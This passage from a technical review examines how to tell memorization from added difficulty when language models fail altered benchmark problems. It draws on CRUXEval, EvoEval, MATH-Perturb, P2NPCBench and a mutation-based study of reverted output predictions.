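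| Edit to the code | CRUXEval: models losing over 10 points | CRUXEval: programs edited, of 800 | CodeNet: models losing over 10 points | CodeNet: programs edited, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables renamed `var1`, `var2` and so on | 1 of 10 | 785 | 0 of 10 | 150 |
| Variables given random names | 1 of 10 | 785 | 1 of 10 | 150 |
| Constants written as sums (5 becomes 7 − 2) | 8 of 10 | 455 | 9 of 10 | 169 |
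| `for` loops exchanged with `while` loops | 1 of 10 | 306 | 7 of 10 | 100 |
| Conditions extended with something always true | 0 of 10 | 374 | 1 of 10 | 134 |

Some of these drops are probably larger than the edits' actual effect. The scores on edited code cover only the programs that each edit could change, while the original scores appear to cover the whole benchmark. DeepSeek V3 scored 65.8% on the 800 original CRUXEval programs and 58.0% on the 306 with exchanged loops. If programs with loops are harder to begin with, exchanging the loops may not have lowered the score at all. The original average would still be 65.8% if the model had scored 58% on those 306 programs before the edit and about 71% on the other 494.

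The result for rewritten constants is more convincing. DeepSeek V3 scored only 46.7% on the 455 programs with this edit, and selection alone could explain that only if the model scored about 91% on the rest. However, the edit also adds arithmetic. A meaning-preserving edit can therefore make a task harder, which weakens it as a control.

The most reliable figures come from TransCoder, one of the other translation benchmarks, because variables could be renamed in all 568 programs. All ten models lost accuracy with both numbered and random names, by a median of about 7 and 8 points respectively. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B lost 17.8 points with numbered names but only 5.4 with random ones, so two ways of renaming variables can affect the same model quite differently.

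These figures show that a drop of ten points can occur without any change in what the program does. Researchers can't simply subtract them from drops in code generation, where they edit a problem statement instead of a program. Each study needs its own estimate, made by rewording the same originals to about the same extent as the requirement edits. Researchers shouldn't take the estimate from another benchmark, because Djiré and colleagues found that sensitivity was consistently higher on MBPP than on other code-generation benchmarks.

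Subtracting this estimate can also remove some of the effect of memory. A new wording may stop the model from recognizing a familiar problem, so part of the drop on reworded originals may come from lost recall. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* uses this drop as its sign of contamination instead of subtracting it as background. Rewording unfamiliar problems too helps separate lost recall from the other effects of rewording, because those problems have no published answer for the model to recall.

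Edits seem to vary widely in how much recall they disrupt. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on CRUXEval for 20 epochs, which roughly tripled its score on the original programs. When they altered the programs with a combination of new loops, rewritten constants and random variable names, the fine-tuning made almost no difference to the score. Some of the gain from fine-tuning remained under other combinations of edits.

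### Changing what the model has seen

Swapping which version is familiar separates difficulty from familiarity directly. Fowler and Zilles suggested it for a later course, with the altered questions as homework and the originals on the exam. For models, the researcher would train one copy on the originals and another on the variants, then test both copies on both versions. These scores are invented:

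| | Score on originals | Score on variants | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on the originals | 85% | 50% | 35 |
| Copy trained on the variants | 65% | 75% | −10 |

If familiarity helps equally in both directions, the drop in the top row is the added difficulty plus the effect of familiarity, and the drop in the bottom row is the added difficulty minus that effect. The added difficulty is then half the sum of the drops (12.5 points), and the effect of familiarity is half their difference (22.5 points). The model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on variants can't be used for the bottom row, because it got no better at them.

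A simpler control is to test a model that was not trained on the original problem, since a variant is equally hard whichever model attempts it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) gives the usual definition of counterfactual memorization as the expected accuracy on an item of models trained with it, minus that of models trained without it. Measuring this exactly requires the compute-intensive retraining that Meeus and colleagues avoided by using earlier checkpoints. Using an older or smaller model is easier, but such a model may fail the variants because it is weaker.

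A clean model can also show that an alteration made the problems easier. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) altered the answer choices of multiple-choice questions, and the clean model's score rose. It was therefore suspicious that a contaminated model improved only slightly. Without the clean model for comparison, that small gain would have looked like evidence of robustness.

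In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) avoided retraining whole models by training adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model). Singh wrote 2,048 new tasks, half in Python and half in SQL, and trained two adapters for each model and language. Each adapter saw the answers to a different half of the tasks. For every task, one adapter had seen the answer and the other hadn't, so differences in difficulty cancelled out.

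Each task offered four possible values to insert into a program, and nothing in the task revealed which was right, so models without exposure could only guess and scored about 25%. Exposure raised accuracy on the Python tasks by 7.2 points for Mistral 7B and 4.3 points for Gemma 4 31B. After a paraphrase, the gains were 7.5 and 4.1 points. Rewording removed almost none of the advantage, unlike the combined code edits in the study by Guan and colleagues.

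Singh's tasks can't measure reversion because the right answer is the same for the original and the variant, but the design would adapt well. A researcher would write new original problems, train two adapters, each on the solutions to a different half, and test both on all the variants. If programs pass the original tests on 25% of the variants when the adapter was trained on the original's solution and on 10% when it wasn't, exposure accounts for 15 points of reversion. The difficulty of the variants can't explain that difference. However, repeated fine-tuning on a few solutions may affect a model more strongly than a single exposure in ordinary training.

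The researcher should also compare how many variants the model solves with each adapter. If the numbers are the same, exposure has probably affected what the wrong answers are more than how many there are.

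## Results from edits that keep or change the solution method

Three benchmarks include both easier and harder alterations of known problems. Xia and colleagues rewrote HumanEval problems in 2024, Huang and colleagues altered competition mathematics problems in 2025, and *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* paired easy and hard versions of classic algorithm problems in October 2026. In all three, model performance dropped sharply on the harder versions. How much of each drop can be attributed to difficulty depends on what the easier versions keep the same.

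### Subtle and difficult rewrites of HumanEval

EvoEval, a benchmark by Xia and colleagues, has 100 "subtle" and 100 "difficult" variants, all written by GPT-4. A subtle variant inverts or replaces one requirement. A difficult variant adds constraints or reasoning steps, or swaps a common requirement for a rarer one. For example, the difficult version of the vowel-counting problem adds a custom list of vowels.

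| Model | HumanEval (all 164 problems) | Subtle | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.5% | 82.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 | 82.3% | 76.0% | 52.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.3% | 81.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B Instruct | 78.0% | 67.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 31.7% | 40.0% | 12.0% |

Across 51 models, scores on the difficult set averaged 58.7% below HumanEval, measured as a fraction of the HumanEval score. The subtle set was 5.0% below HumanEval but 24.0% below its own originals, which were easier than average. (Gemma 7B actually scored higher on the subtle set than on HumanEval.)

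On average, performance on the difficult set is also about 57% below that on the subtle set (1 − 0.413/0.95). This is the closest the design comes to estimating how much added difficulty lowers performance. The estimate assumes that the two sets started from equally easy originals, that subtle edits add no difficulty, and that models revert equally often on both. The last assumption is doubtful because difficult statements are two-thirds longer than HumanEval's on average, while subtle ones are about 10% shorter, so a model is less likely to overlook the change in a difficult variant. Even so, difficulty is probably the main reason for the gap.

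The cause of the 24.0% drop on subtle variants is much less clear. Xia and colleagues judged these variants to be about as difficult as the original problems, but they had no human solve rates to confirm this.

Another of their experiments shows how much accuracy can fall when a task is longer but neither part of it is new. They joined pairs of HumanEval problems so that the output of one became the input of the next. In one joined problem, the program must add two numbers and then multiply the odd digits of the result. GPT-4 solved only 766 (75%) of the 1,018 joined problems whose parts it had solved separately, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 407 (47%) of its 863. A model may sometimes have written a program for only one part, but no published solution to either part solves the joined problem.

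Xia and colleagues also tried making problems easier by splitting 50 originals into two smaller problems each. GPT-4 solved 47 of the originals, but it solved both halves of only 37 of those 47. They suggest that models may be recovering programs seen in training without being able to generalize the concepts in them. However, this measure creates a drop by itself, because it requires two successes where the original required one and starts from originals the model had already solved. Counting each half separately, GPT-4 solved 87% of the halves, against 94% of the originals, but the other seven models did better on the halves. For example, Claude 3 Opus went from 78% to 80%, and Gemini 1.0 Pro from 38% to 70%.

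Anyone could run the failing programs on the original problems' tests, because EvoEval's public repository includes the reference solutions, the tests and programs written by more than 50 models. The original and altered problems would need equally demanding tests, since stricter tests alone can lower a score. On HumanEval, for example, the extended tests lower WizardCoder 34B's score from 61.6% to 54.3%.

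### Small edits to competition mathematics

MATH-Perturb, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, allows a cleaner comparison because every original problem has both kinds of edit. The 279 originals come from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two variants of each, changing as little text as possible. The simple variant is a same-method edit, usually a change of numbers, that leaves the original method working. The hard variant is a harder-method edit that makes the original method fail, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or making a number too large for brute force.

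Every edit changes the final answer, so a model can't get credit by repeating the original answer. A second annotator checked each answer. The models were not allowed to run code, because a brute-force program would have solved many of the problems trivially.

| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits | Wrong answers on hard edits that match the original's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.27% | 94.98% | 78.49% | 9 of 60 (15%) |
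| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.47% | 91.04% | 78.14% | 10 of 61 (16%) |
| GPT-4o | 67.03% | 62.01% | 39.43% | 14 of 169 (8%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.52% | 58.42% | 38.71% | 13 of 171 (8%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.56% | 31.54% | 10.04% | 18 of 251 (7%) |

OpenAI's o1-mini made 16 errors on the originals, 14 on the simple edits and 60 on the hard ones. New numbers and slightly different wording evidently didn't hurt its performance, so the drop of almost 16 points on hard edits must come from the change of method. Such a change can lower the score because the new method is harder to find, but also because the model may keep using the old one. Some of the drop must be due to difficulty, since the annotators deliberately wrote problems that needed harder skills, but the scores alone don't show how much.

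Huang and colleagues edited 164 problems from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set, which allows a rough comparison of familiar and less familiar problems. MetaMath 13B, a model specialized in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the training-set originals but 7.3% of their simple variants. On the test-set problems, its score rose slightly, from 5.2% on the originals to 7.8% on the simple variants. The annotators made the same kind of edit to both sets, so added difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop on the training problems.

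The stronger models show no such pattern. On hard edits, o1-mini lost 14.6 points on problems from the training set and 17.4 on those from the test set. This is only weak evidence against memorization, because both sets are public and o1-mini may have seen both.

### What 20 inspected errors can show

Huang and colleagues also looked at errors on hard variants that a model failed after solving the original problem or its simple variant. There were 56 such problems for o1-mini and 115 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After manually inspecting 20 errors, they estimated that memorization caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's.

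If they read 20 errors from each model, those percentages correspond to eight errors for o1-mini and five for Claude. The 95% Wilson intervals run from 22% to 61% for o1-mini and from 11% to 47% for Claude. This sample is large enough to show that such errors are fairly common, but too small to show that they make up a larger share for the stronger model, because a difference of three errors could easily be chance.

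The interval also leaves the cause of o1-mini's drop very uncertain. Applied to the model's 56 errors, it gives between 12 and 34 problems, or about 4 to 12 percentage points of a drop of almost 16. Reading all 56 errors would have removed most of this uncertainty and taken less than three times the work.

In some of the errors attributed to memorization, the model assumed that a changed condition still held. In others, it applied the old technique without checking whether it still worked. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they are sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter is sitting next to the second and the second next to the third. Claude reduced this to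 the original condition and answered 1/12 instead of 1/36.

When Huang and colleagues repeated that problem 20 times, Claude got it right in half the attempts, and only 30% of its mistakes were of this kind. A single attempt at each problem can therefore miss a tendency to revert, or make it look stronger than it is.

The other errors were slips in arithmetic or algebra, unjustified claims, missing cases and gaps in knowledge, all of which are common in mathematics. Weaker models made them more often. A harder problem gives a model more opportunities for all of these errors, so they are what one would expect from added difficulty.

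However, deciding which errors count as memorization takes judgement. In another example, the original problem asks for all integers that satisfy an equation, and the variant changes the equation and asks for the smallest. o1-mini correctly found 10 and 13, but gave both as its answer instead of only 10. Huang and colleagues class this as memorizing the desired outcome. They may be right, but a model that had never seen the original could also overlook the word "smallest" after a long calculation.

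Counting wrong answers that match the original's answer avoids this judgement and is the closest thing in MATH-Perturb to a reversion share. For o1-mini it gives 15%, far below the 40% found by reading, because a model that applies the old method to new numbers usually gets an answer that fits neither problem. The two-integer answer above, for example, doesn't match the original's answer of 5. But an unrelated mistake can produce the old answer by accident, especially when that answer is a small whole number.

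Across all 18 models, 6.5% of wrong answers to hard edits matched the answer to the original problem, compared with 4.5% for simple edits. A match on a simple edit is stronger evidence that the model ignored the change, since it could have solved the variant by the method it already knew. None of o1-mini's 14 wrong answers to simple edits matched. Huang and colleagues also compared the full text of the responses and found only one case, from Gemma 2 9B, of a model repeating its response to the original problem.

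### Showing the model the original solution

Huang and colleagues then put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as a worked example. This test is useful because it gives the model the old solution without changing the variant's difficulty. For comparison, they replaced the example with a random problem of the same category.

| Model | Hard edits, no example | Random example | Original as example | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
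|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 78.5% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 24 | 24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.6% | 52.0% | 60.6% | 38 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 37.3% | 43.0% | 41 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.7% | 40.9% | 49.5% | 57 | 27 |

The last two columns compare giving the model the original problem as an example with giving it no example. Huang and colleagues attribute the answers that became wrong to the old solution misleading the model. This probably explains some of them, but answers also change between runs of the same prompt. Even without an example, a model with a 75% chance of solving each of 100 problems would turn about 19 right answers into wrong ones on a second run (100 × 0.75 × 0.25). Running the no-example test twice would have shown how many changes to expect by chance. Checking whether the newly wrong answers matched the answer to the original problem would have been even better.

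Overall, the old solution didn't lower these four models' scores, and it helped more than a random example did. On simple edits, where its method still applied, it raised Claude's score from 58.4% to 83.2%. So access to the old solution doesn't by itself make a model fail the altered problem. But a solution in the prompt is easier to compare with the new problem than one recalled from training, so the result may understate the harm that recall can do.

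### Problems on either side of a complexity boundary

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* introduces P2NPCBench, a benchmark with 12 families of coding problems. Each family is designed so that a small structural change separates a problem in the class P from an NP-complete one.

A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n². For an NP-complete problem, a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one that quickly. If any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, then they all do.

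The simplest pair is graph colouring with two colours and with three. The program must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. With two colours, choosing a colour for one point forces the colours of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, and so on. With three, each neighbour has two options, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

| Family | Version in P | NP-complete version | Average score, P | Average score, NP-complete |
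|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Two colours | Three colours | 74.7% | 40.0% |
| Cheapest network | Connect every site | Connect only some required sites | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| Machine scheduling | Two machines, same order for every job | Each job has its own order | 73.6% | 28.6% |
| Matching | Pairs | Triples | 69.6% | 64.4% |
| Edge colouring | Bipartite networks (two groups, links only between them) | Networks with three links at every point | 26.7% | 24.2% |

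Twelve models averaged 63.8% on the problems in P and 35.4% on their NP-complete counterparts. Every model did worse on the NP-complete problems, including the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 94.4% to 68.4%. The researchers conclude that current models "often recognise familiar problems rather than reason about their structure".

The gap between twins is poor evidence for that conclusion. A model that reasoned perfectly about structure would still find the NP-complete problems harder, because no fast general method for solving them is known. Some three-colouring tests use networks of up to about 1,200 points, built around a hidden solution that, according to the paper, is infeasible to find by search. Even a good program may fail these tests, though they aren't all out of reach, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 52.4% of the three-colouring statements.

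The NP-complete problems come from textbooks and standard catalogues, and some are at least as well known as their twins in P. The paper describes one of the algorithms in P, for arranging the points of a tree in a line, as rarely taught, so there is no particular reason to expect a model to default to that version. Unlike a published problem and its new variant, the twins don't differ consistently in familiarity, so the 28-point gap between them can't be attributed to models doing worse on unfamiliar problems.

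Raising the time limit from one second to ten improved the average on NP-complete problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%, and the researchers argue from this that slow programs explain few of the failures. But correct programs that take exponential time would gain little from the longer limit, as wrong programs would. If the running time doubles with each added element, ten times as long allows only about three more elements.

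### How the programs failed

The types of failure say more than the time limits do. The researchers classified each failed test, and combining their percentages with the overall failure rates gives the share of all tests that ended in each way:

| Result of the test | NP-complete: share of failures | NP-complete: share of all tests | P: share of failures | P: share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
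| Runtime error | 44.1% | 26.9% | 23.2% | 8.7% |
| Wrong answer | 33.2% | 20.2% | 46.6% | 17.5% |
| Time limit exceeded | 22.7% | 13.8% | 30.2% | 11.4% |
| All failures | 100% | 60.9% | 100% | 37.6% |

The failure rate is 23 points higher on the NP-complete problem in each pair than on the easier one. Runtime errors account for about 18 of those points, and wrong answers for fewer than three. If models were mainly writing working programs for the easier problem, one would expect more wrong answers, since those programs would usually run and print something.

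The 44.1% figure is an estimate from rerunning 300 supposed wrong answers, and sampling error puts the true value between roughly 40% and 48%. The figure counts tests rather than programs. Each NP-complete family has about 36 tests on average, and a program with a syntax error fails every test it is given.

Nearly half of the crashes (46.5%) were syntax or indentation errors, caused by cut-off code or by explanatory text inside the code block. Another 27.1% came from misreading the input format. Neither kind of error is much evidence of whether the model recognized the wrong problem. Difficulty may also lead to cut-off code, if a model uses up its token limit while reasoning about a hard problem.

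### Wordings chosen because models failed

The better evidence for recognition comes from rewording, which P2NPCBench did separately from the change of complexity class. Gemini 3.1 Pro reworded each problem statement without changing its correct answers, and four other models then tried to solve it. This repeated until all four failed, for at most ten rounds. The rewrites variously moved the problem to a new setting, removed textbook terms, stated limits indirectly, or made an easy problem look as though it needed advanced methods.

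The final wordings lowered the twelve tested models' average score by 29.6 points on problems in P (from 86.0% to 56.4%) and by 19.5 points on NP-complete problems (from 61.4% to 41.9%). The drop on the easier class, P, is also about twice as large in log-odds, so its higher starting score doesn't fully explain the larger drop.

Satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false values meets a list of conditions, gives the clearest sign that wording matters apart from difficulty. Each condition involves at most two variables in the version in P and at most three in the NP-complete version, so any program for the three-variable version also solves the two-variable one, given enough time. Yet rewording lowered scores by 48.6 points on the two-variable version and 8.7 on the three-variable version, after which models did worse on the two-variable version. Larger test inputs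 may partly explain this. But the fast algorithm depends on noticing a special structure, and models seem to have noticed it much less often without the textbook phrasing, which fits the researchers' interpretation quite well.

The size of the loss is harder to interpret because the procedure kept rewriting problems until models failed, so it reflects the effect of unusually damaging wordings. In Xia and colleagues' study, ordinary rewording lowered instruction-following models' performance by about 4%. The four models used to steer the rewriting were not among the twelve tested, so the losses aren't due only to chance failures in the original attempts, though some of the twelve are closely related to those four.

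The comparison between classes has a similar problem. Statements in P went through more rounds of rewriting on average (6.6 against 5.0) because it was harder to make the four models fail on them, and the extra rewriting may explain part of the larger loss in P. When rewording stopped working, the procedure could also search for test inputs that made the still-passing programs fail, so stricter tests may have contributed to the losses in both classes.

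A few rewrites also changed the task by mistake. Three annotators checked 480 statements and judged 20 (4.2%) unfaithful, and the researchers removed those. At the same rate, about 70 of the unchecked statements would be faulty. One of the published averages is also odd, because models scored 35.4% over all the NP-complete statements but 41.9% on the final wordings, which should be the hardest. Different weighting of the families might explain this, but the 19.5-point loss deserves some caution until someone checks.

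### Whether failing programs solved the twin

Checking whether programs that failed an NP-complete problem solve its easier counterpart would directly test the researchers' interpretation. The paper and its appendices report no such check, though they examine ten failing programs in detail.

Two of the ten show signs of solving an easier problem. One is an unfinished program for edge colouring that includes a planned check for whether the network is bipartite, the property that makes the twin easy. The other tried to route several goods through a network by a method that allows fractional amounts, although the problem required whole numbers. Allowing fractions also makes the problem easier, but the result is not the twin, which has only one kind of goods.

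Three others used sound methods that were too slow or needed too much memory. One would have built a table with 2⁵⁰ entries, over a quadrillion, to arrange 50 points in a line. Another listed every combination of 120 required sites (and also misread the input). These models used an exhaustive method, as the problem required, but the test was too large for their programs. The remaining five programs had ordinary mistakes, such as confusing the number of tasks with the number of time slots. The researchers chose the ten to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the proportions can't be generalized to the rest.

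Running the failing programs on the twin's tests would require inputs that distinguish programs that reverted to the twin's solution from correct general ones. In most families, the version in P is a special case of the NP-complete one, so a correct general program would also pass the twin's smaller tests.

For colouring, three points all linked to one another are enough to tell the two versions apart. They can be coloured with three colours but not two, so a program that answers "no" has probably solved the two-colour problem. For the cheapest network, suppose a link costing 1 joins the two required sites, and an optional third site costs 5 to reach. The correct cost is 1, but a program that connects every site returns 6. P2NPCBench already has reference solvers for both versions of every family, so generating more inputs like these and comparing the outputs should take little extra work.

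## A study of reverted answers in predicting program output

Yang and colleagues combined a reversion check with a control for difficulty, though they tested models on reading programs instead of writing them. They gave each model a short Python function with one input and asked it to predict the return value. In a separate query, they asked it to do the same for a version with one operator or constant changed.

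One of their functions, `slice`, returns part of a list:

```
def slice(lst, start, end):
    result = []
    for i in range(len(lst)):
        if i >= start and i < end:
            result.append(lst[i])
    return result
```

For the list [10, 20, 30, 40, 50] with start 2 and end 5, the original program returns [30, 40, 50]. Changing `i >= start` to `i > start` makes the answer [40, 50], so a model that still answers [30, 40, 50] has reverted. The prompt tells the model to execute the program exactly as written, even if it is incorrect, so correcting an apparent bug would not justify the original answer. The program determines the answer, so there is also no ambiguous problem statement to misread.

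### Making the altered programs

The method comes from mutation testing, in which software engineers plant small faults in a program to find out whether its tests catch them. A program altered in this way is a mutant. For each program and input, the algorithm of Yang and colleagues works in three steps:

1. It makes every possible single change of five kinds: to an arithmetic operator (+ becomes −), a comparison (< becomes <=), a logical operator (`and` becomes `or`), a keyword (`continue` becomes `break`) or a number (1 becomes 0).
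2. It runs each mutant on the input and discards any that crash or return the same output as the original.
3. From the rest, it keeps the mutant that executes the most similar lines to the original, choosing at random if several tie.

In `slice`, changing `i < end` to `i <= end` doesn't change the output for this input because the list has no position 5, so step 2 discards that mutant. Changing `and` to `or` makes the function return the whole list, and changing `>=` to `>` makes it return [40, 50]. These two mutants both execute every line, as the original does, so one is chosen at random.

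Step 2 guarantees that every input is discriminating. Step 3 uses line coverage to keep the mutant about as complex as the original, but line coverage normally records only whether a line ran, not how often. A mutant that repeats a loop ten times instead of three could count as a perfect match and still take much more work to trace. If no mutant remains, the original is also removed from the dataset.

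### Familiar and unfamiliar programs

The familiar programs are 112 common list functions, including ten sorting algorithms and two search algorithms. GPT-4o wrote the code, so a model may not have seen these exact programs before, but it can recall how a function called `slice` or `binary_search` normally behaves.

To get unfamiliar programs, Yang and colleagues built a small language of list operations, such as appending an element, removing the first one, or applying an operation to every element. They randomly sampled 100 programs from it and translated them into Python. These programs are valid but serve no purpose, and they use names like `f1`, `a1` and `v1`. A typical one puts its first list inside another list, removes elements from its second list, and then returns one or the other depending on a comparison. Every program in both collections comes with three inputs.

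They measured four things for each pair of programs:

| | Answer is correct for the original | Answer is correct for the mutant |
|---|---|---|
| **Model sees the original** | Original correctness | Original reversion |
| **Model sees the mutant** | Mutation reversion | Mutation correctness |

Each model answered every question five times, and each measure is the average percentage of answers of that kind. The correctness rates include programs that return True or False, but the reversion rates leave them out because every wrong answer would look like a reversion.

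Original reversion serves as the baseline, because accidental matches should be about equally common in both directions.

### Why added difficulty is an unlikely cause

These are the results for five of the ten models:

| Model | List functions: original | List functions: mutant | List functions: mutation reversion | Small language: original | Small language: mutant | Small language: mutation reversion |
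|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% | 45.8% | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99.6% | 73.4% | 26.1% | 85.7% | 87.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 91.3% | 93.5% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 0.6% | 97.7% | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek-Coder-33B lost 54 points on the list functions and only 0.3 on the small-language programs, although the same algorithm made both sets of mutants. If changing one operator made a program much harder to trace, the score on the small-language programs should have fallen too. The wrong answers are further evidence against that explanation. On the list functions, the model gave the original's answer for 54.0% of mutants but the mutant's answer for only 2.3% of originals. On the small-language programs, the two rates were nearly equal, at 7.6%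 and 7.0%.

This model is a poor test on its own, however, because it could trace fewer than half of the original small-language programs. The ones it solved may have been so simple that changing an operator hardly mattered. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's starting scores were much closer, at 99.6% on the list functions and 85.7% on the small language. It kept about 74% of its original score on the list functions. The same proportional loss would have lowered its small-language score to about 63%, but that score rose slightly, to 87.2%. GPT-4o's starting scores were closer still, and its score also fell only on the list functions.

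Of the seven models without special training in reasoning, five did worse on the mutated list functions than on the mutated small-language programs. Familiar functions that no longer behaved normally were evidently harder for them to follow than programs with no purpose.

Given the comparison, the edits probably didn't add much difficulty, but tracing a program can be hard even without them. DeepSeek-Coder-33B's 45.8% on unfamiliar programs suggests that many of its correct answers on the original list functions came from recognizing the function. On mutants of around 15 lines, its reversion rate reached 77%, and the gap between originals and mutants was 80 points. A model that can't trace a long program may guess from what the function usually does. That is still reversion, but better tracing might fix it without any change in what the model remembers.

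The two collections also differ in ways other than familiarity. In the published examples, the mutation in `slice` moves a boundary, while the one in a small-language program changes an index from 3 to 2, which is probably easier to follow. If the collections contain different mixtures of mutations, that could explain some of the gap between them.

Names are a more serious difference. The mutated `slice` is still called `slice`, so a model that relies on the name will give the old answer even if it has no memory of any particular code. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that names matter in *When Names Disappear*. They kept each program the same, changed its input so that the correct output was different, and counted how often a model gave the output for the old input. They left out programs with few possible outputs. On a set of 96 complex competition solutions, Llama 4 Maverick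 gave the old output in nine cases. The count fell to five when they replaced the names with confusing strings such as rows of ones, and to three with misleading names. DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output on this set. These counts are small, but their direction fits the idea that names prompt a model to recall an answer. Repeating the experiment of Yang and colleagues with the list functions renamed `f1`, `f2` and so on would show how much of the reversion depends on the name.

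Sampling error is not a serious worry for the larger effects. Even if each function's three inputs and five answers counted as one observation, the 95% interval around DeepSeek-Coder-33B's 54.0% would be only about ±10 points.

### Contest solutions before and after the training cutoff

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on human solutions to LeetCode contest problems. They used 184 program–input pairs from May to August 2023, before every model's training cutoff, and 190 from August 2024 to January 2025, after all of the cutoffs.

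| Model | Contest date | Original correctness | Mutation correctness | Original reversion | Mutation reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | Before cutoff | 46.8% | 24.0% | 10.6% | 29.8% |
| | After cutoff | 34.5% | 25.5% | 12.8% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Before cutoff | 80.4% | 68.0% | 4.1% | 18.3% |
| | After cutoff | 75.8% | 69.1% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | Before cutoff | 91.2% | 77.9% | 1.4% | 12.2% |
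| | After cutoff | 89.4% | 79.6% | 3.7% | 8.6% |

All three models lost more points on the older solutions than on the newer ones. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, for instance, dropped 22.8 points on the older set and 9.0 on the newer one. Its scores on the two sets of mutants were almost the same, so the difference comes from its higher score on the older originals, which suggests that memorization contributed to that score.

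Mutation reversion on the newer solutions is small once the baseline is subtracted. DeepSeek-Coder-33B gave the original's answer for 16.0% of the newer mutants, but it also gave the mutant's answer for 12.8% of the newer originals. The excess is 3.2 points, compared with 19.2 on the older solutions. From the older solutions to the newer ones, the excess also falls from 14.2 points to 5.0 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and from 10.8 to 4.9 for GPT-4o.

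A small excess therefore remains on programs that the models had almost certainly not seen. Yang and colleagues suggest that models fall back on common programming patterns, which new contest solutions still contain. If they are right, recent problems are still partly familiar to the models, so there is good reason to include artificial programs as well.

### Letting the model choose a program

In another experiment, the model saw both versions side by side without being told that one was altered. It chose the program it was more confident about and predicted that program's output. Yang and colleagues ran each pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to choose the first program.

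With the list functions, every model preferred the original, from 79.0% of the time for DeepSeek-Coder-7B to 98.9% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. With the small-language programs, the models preferred the original between 46.6% and 55.8% of the time, which is close to chance. This supports the assumption that mutation makes the list functions less familiar but leaves the small-language programs as unfamiliar as before.

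The prompt may have contributed to the preference in some models. Six of the ten received a worked example in which the solver chooses a program because it "looks similar to how one might implement the capitalize() function". A model that followed this example would choose the familiar program. But GPT-4o and the three reasoning models, which received no example, still chose the original list function at least 95% of the time.

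The preference hardly lowered the reasoning models' accuracy. o3-mini chose the original in 97.4% of cases, yet it correctly predicted the output of 99.9% of the mutants in the main experiment. A model can evidently identify the more normal version and still follow the other one when asked.

The results for models that chose the mutant are much weaker evidence because this choice was rare. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B chose a mutated list function in only about 20 runs. It was correct in 40.0% of these cases and reverted in 69.2%.

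### Reversion rates and failure rates

Those two percentages add up to more than 100 only because they cover different programs. The reversion figure leaves out the Boolean functions, which the correctness figure includes, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a valid reversion share.

In the main experiment, DeepSeek-Coder-33B failed 62.7% of the mutated list functions and reverted on 54.0%, so 86% of its failures seem to have been reversions. If a fifth of the functions return Booleans and the model failed 30% of those, it must have failed about 71% of the others, and reversions would be 76% of the failures on non-Boolean functions. If it instead failed 70% of the Boolean functions, the share would be 89%. Most failures are reversions in both cases, but calculating the exact share requires the failure rate on non-Boolean functions alone, which the paper doesn't give.

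### Reasoning models and later tests

The ten models came out between November 2023 and March 2025, and reversion fell sharply over that time. On the mutated list functions, the rate was 3.0% for QwQ-32B, 0.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and zero for o3-mini. The results on LeetCode were similar, with o3-mini scoring at least 99.8% on every set and never reverting on a mutant. DeepSeek-R1 still reverted on 3.6% of the older LeetCode mutants and failed 4.2% of them overall.

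Reasoning models could write any amount before answering, while the DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder models had a limit of 4,096 tokens. But GPT-4o had no such limit and still reverted on 16.0% of the mutated list functions, so the limit alone doesn't explain the contrast.

No later study seems to have repeated these reversion measures on newer models. Le and colleagues' count of old outputs comes closest. Other studies have altered output-prediction problems but reported accuracy instead. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) found lower accuracy after mutations intended to add very little complexity, and *RepoReasoner* (2026) found the same after changing the inputs and outputs of code from real repositories. Both attribute the drops to memorization, which is plausible, but as in code generation, a drop in accuracy could also come from genuine difficulty.

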